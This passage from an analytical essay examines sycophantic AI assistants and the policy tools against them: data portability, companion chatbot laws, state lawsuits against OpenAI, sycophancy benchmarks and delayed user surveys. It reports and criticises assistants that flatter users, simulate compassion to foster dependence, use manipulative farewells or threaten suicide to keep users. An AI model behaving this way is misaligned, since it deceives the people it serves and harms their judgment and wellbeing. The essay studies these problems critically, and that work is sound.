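Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has let people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they provided to a company and take it to a competitor. European regulators read "provided" to include what a service observes while someone uses it, but not what the company infers. Someone using an AI assistant in the EU can therefore take the messages that mention her nut allergy, but may have no right to take a note that she accepts criticism better after a compliment, although she can ask to see it.

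The regulation requires a direct transfer between companies only where it is technically feasible, and it doesn't oblige the new company to use what it receives. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires continuous, real-time transfers, but only from large platforms and only for services the European Commission has designated. The import tools available in autumn 2026 did not share a format. With a common format, a newcomer could build one import tool instead of one for each rival.

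Weaker lock-in gives companies less reason to flatter newcomers. In the earlier example, an extra $40 of later profit from each user made a company willing to flatter at a cost of up to $10.40 per user. If a tool that let users transfer everything except attachment reduced that extra profit to $25, the limit would fall by a fifth of the $15 difference, to $7.40.

But the same tool makes it easier for a rival with a flattering assistant to take users from a company with a frank one. Suppose a man with no attachment to his assistant would lose $15 worth of history by switching, and values the rival's flattery at $3 a month. Switching is worthwhile only if he expects to enjoy the flattery for more than five months. If the tool cuts his loss to $3, he needs to expect only a little more than one month, and the new assistant can use his imported history to please him from the first day.

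Portability lets users who dislike flattery leave a flattering assistant as easily as others can switch to one, so the market follows users' tastes more closely. That should improve programming help more than advice about quarrels. Attachment is still worth as much to a company as before.

Dorri and Zwick say that enforceable rights to portability and erasure should be among the limits on a company's power over its users. They also suggest designing systems to forget, for example by limiting how long they store data. Deleting a user's data after a set time protects her in a way that letting her download it can't, because the company no longer holds what she said about, for example, her divorce. But it also destroys history that she might have wanted to take with her.

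### Laws on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

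The word "only" makes it hard to exempt a general assistant that people also confide in. CalMatters (2025) gave ChatGPT as an example of a covered chatbot, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether the law applies. The Future of Privacy Forum expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue (*Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). Memory and a warm manner both make an assistant more likely to fall under the law.

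The duties are light. Operators must publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide and tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. For users they know to be minors, they must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Most would never see the reminder, though it may reach the few who talk for hours.

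Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the law doesn't prohibit flattery or releasing whichever version of a model brings the most people back, so a company could comply fully and still do everything described in step 5.

A stricter Californian bill, Assembly Bill 1064, addressed the incentive more directly. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said it targeted "addictive engagement", among other traits (Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025)). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it might in effect ban children from using chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025).

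In September 2026 Newsom signed further laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). These limits restrict how long people spend with a chatbot, but a company that earns its money from subscriptions cares more about whether they return. The limits would probably make no difference to a teenager who talks to an assistant for twenty minutes every night.

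New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind adults as well as minors that they are not talking to a human. It defines a companion as a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue. But it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue more easily in New York than in California that ChatGPT isn't covered.

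The EU's AI Act has a broader ban that has covered general assistants since February 2025. Companies may not offer an AI system that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, where this is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, that would be about $2.8 billion if a 12-month period matched its turnover rate in the third quarter of 2026.

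This rule might well prohibit a companion from threatening suicide to stop someone leaving, but it probably wouldn't prohibit a year of small compliments, because a regulator would struggle to show which compliment distorted which decision. Eom and colleagues similarly argue that the Act's drafters mainly had task-based systems in mind, whereas harm from a relationship builds up over weeks or months.

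China's internet regulator targeted design more directly in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft would bar providers of human-like, emotionally engaging AI services from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The ban on obstruction would cover manipulative farewells and is easy to test. The ban on these design goals is harder to enforce, because a planning document is more likely to state a goal such as 5% more daily users than to mention dependence.

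Many of these laws rely on people acting on what they are told. The users of AI companions whom Eom and colleagues interviewed kept using them despite knowing the risks, and some felt stigmatised by the safety features. They wanted platforms to take more responsibility, but wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had already sued in June. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits on 13 and 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms range from suicide and violence to poor tax advice.

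The states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Arizona's claim that OpenAI concealed its use of "dark patterns", or designs that steer people against their own interests. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) criticises ChatGPT's memory, and the Miami Herald summarises the complaint's theory of why agreement is profitable. Trials and cost figures support some of these claims better than others.

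| Design choice | Allegation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users | Florida: it lengthens chats, which produce data and sell subscriptions | Plausible for subscriptions, but longer chats also cost OpenAI money |
| Imitating human emotion | Arizona: a hidden way to foster dependence | In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting grew faster with friendlier chatbots |
| Memory switched on by default | Florida: it draws users further into engagement | In the same trial, memory did not make chatbots more engaging |

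Montana's case rests on a rule that addresses the incentive more directly than anything in Senate Bill 243. It bars companies from using a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use without consent. Read literally, that could cover a warm manner or a follow-up question. But teenagers can consent for themselves, and only younger children need a parent's consent, so companies might comply just by adding a checkbox.

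Arizona's claim has a similar weakness. If the offence is hiding the flattery, OpenAI could fix it by adding a notice that ChatGPT may agree too readily, without changing the model. Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that a warning would help people but not fully protect them. Arizona also separately claims that the design itself is unfair, and a notice would not resolve that claim.

Lawsuits change a company's calculation through expected damages, the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle similar claims about teenagers and social media. If OpenAI saw a one-in-three chance of paying that much over four years, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion a year, or about $3.57 a month for each of the 35 million subscribers it had at an early count.

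In the earlier market where everyone likes flattery, a company facing a flattering rival earns $4.50 by staying frank and (12 − k)/2 by flattering, where k is the cost of flattery per user. It therefore stops flattering when k rises above $3, so $3.57 would be enough. But damages deter flattery only to the extent that the company would owe less if it stopped. If nine-tenths of the exposure came from medical advice, children's data and other matters, the deterrent would be only 36 cents. Even in the market where 40% of users dislike flattery, deterring it takes more than 60 cents.

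Liability also requires a provable injury. The parents of a teenager who died can sue, but a woman whose brother never apologised because a chatbot told him he was right has no obvious claim. The cheapest way for companies to avoid lawsuits over suicide or delusions may be to end conversations with distressed people quickly, which would not stop them from flattering everyone else.

The evidence these suits reveal may matter as much as their outcomes. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Those records could include the retention trials that outside researchers can't run. Most of the earlier private plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to beat Google's Gemini to market, according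 to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Proof of that would be much more direct evidence of competition's role than the April 2025 update is.

### Tests and audits

If buyers could compare assistants on candour as easily as on price, a company could win customers by being honest. Published tests don't yet allow this. Ye and colleagues report that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which examines how a model responds to people seeking personal advice. Both results can be right, so Google could advertise the ELEPHANT result while its rivals advertise the SycEval one.

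Most research has examined the kind of sycophancy that is easiest to score. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly give in on checkable facts. Only one covered models that convey deference to a user's abilities without open praise. A company that tuned its assistant to the popular tests could earn a good score even if the assistant lowered its standards when judging a novelist's first draft.

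A single score could also reward the wrong fix. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and others that tested kind, validating language separately from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while the one-sided facts mainly made their opinions more extreme. If that holds elsewhere, a company could make its chatbot present balanced facts, keep most of the pleasant tone, and lose few users. A test that counted only compliments would instead encourage the company to cut the validation and leave the one-sided facts in place.

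Auditors should report separate results for factual agreement, selective evidence and unearned praise. They should keep some questions private so that companies can't train on them, and should test long conversations with memory switched on. Such tests might be most useful if a chatbot had to pass them before release, as Slingshot already requires for its mental health chatbot.

Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can't tell why a company chose it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists what remained unknown three months after the GPT-4o update, including who approved it, what score would have blocked it, and how OpenAI checked that its corrections worked. OpenAI had published only general descriptions of those corrections and had not arranged independent verification. It has since published scores for emotional reliance from tests it writes and runs itself. An auditor with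 access to a company's A/B tests could check whether it had released a version its own staff considered too flattering.

### Asking users later

Instead of measuring thumbs-up ratings and whether users return daily, a company could also ask users a month later whether the assistant's advice had helped. By then, someone who followed bad tax advice might have heard from the tax office. The company could use the answers to choose between versions of the assistant even if it had too few to train a model.

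Suppose 60% of users say yes about one version and 62% about another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company needs about 9,300 answers for each version. If only 2% of people respond, it has to survey about 470,000 users per version. That is less than one in two thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users, but it could be more than a start-up's total users. Smaller companies would need to pay people to answer or pool their data through an independent research group.

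A rating collected a month later can still be wrong. A café owner ruined by the assistant's advice may blame a wet summer and still rate the advice highly, and people who quit the assistant in disgust may ignore the survey. For advice on personal quarrels, a company would do better to have independent readers judge a sample of conversations, with the users' consent. Waiting a month for results also delays releases, and a rival might take the lead in that time.

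### Acting together and acting alone

When flattery wins customers from a frank rival, a company that stops flattering can lose customers to one that doesn't. A lawsuit against one company has the same problem. In the two-company example, if damages of more than $3 per user made OpenAI frank while its rival kept flattering, OpenAI would lose a quarter of its customers. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That position serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it also makes economic sense. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures after its own settlement.

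Laws that bind every company are therefore the natural remedy for the shared dilemma, provided they cover general assistants as well as companion apps. Even without a law, regular public tests can help by showing companies when a rival has started to flatter, and monthly results would make it much less attractive to start. In the earlier example with a 50-cent cost, if a rival copied the first company to flatter after one month, the first company's gain was wiped out within five more months. If the rival took six months to notice, the gain would last for more than two further years.

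A company can adopt some remedies without waiting for its competitors because they bring in enough business to cover their expense. A good tool for importing data from other assistants attracts customers. A setting that makes the assistant more candid does too, as long as enough people want it. The company could make this setting more useful by letting people choose candour in advance and delaying any change until the next day. A writer who asked for criticism last week would then still get it tonight, even if she would now rather have praise. Measuring success some time after a conversation is cheap for a large company, though it may lose some users in the short run if it acts on the results.

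A complete export of a user's history, including what the assistant has inferred about her, mostly helps the company's rivals. Few companies will offer one unless the law requires it, and the EU's portability right does not clearly do so.
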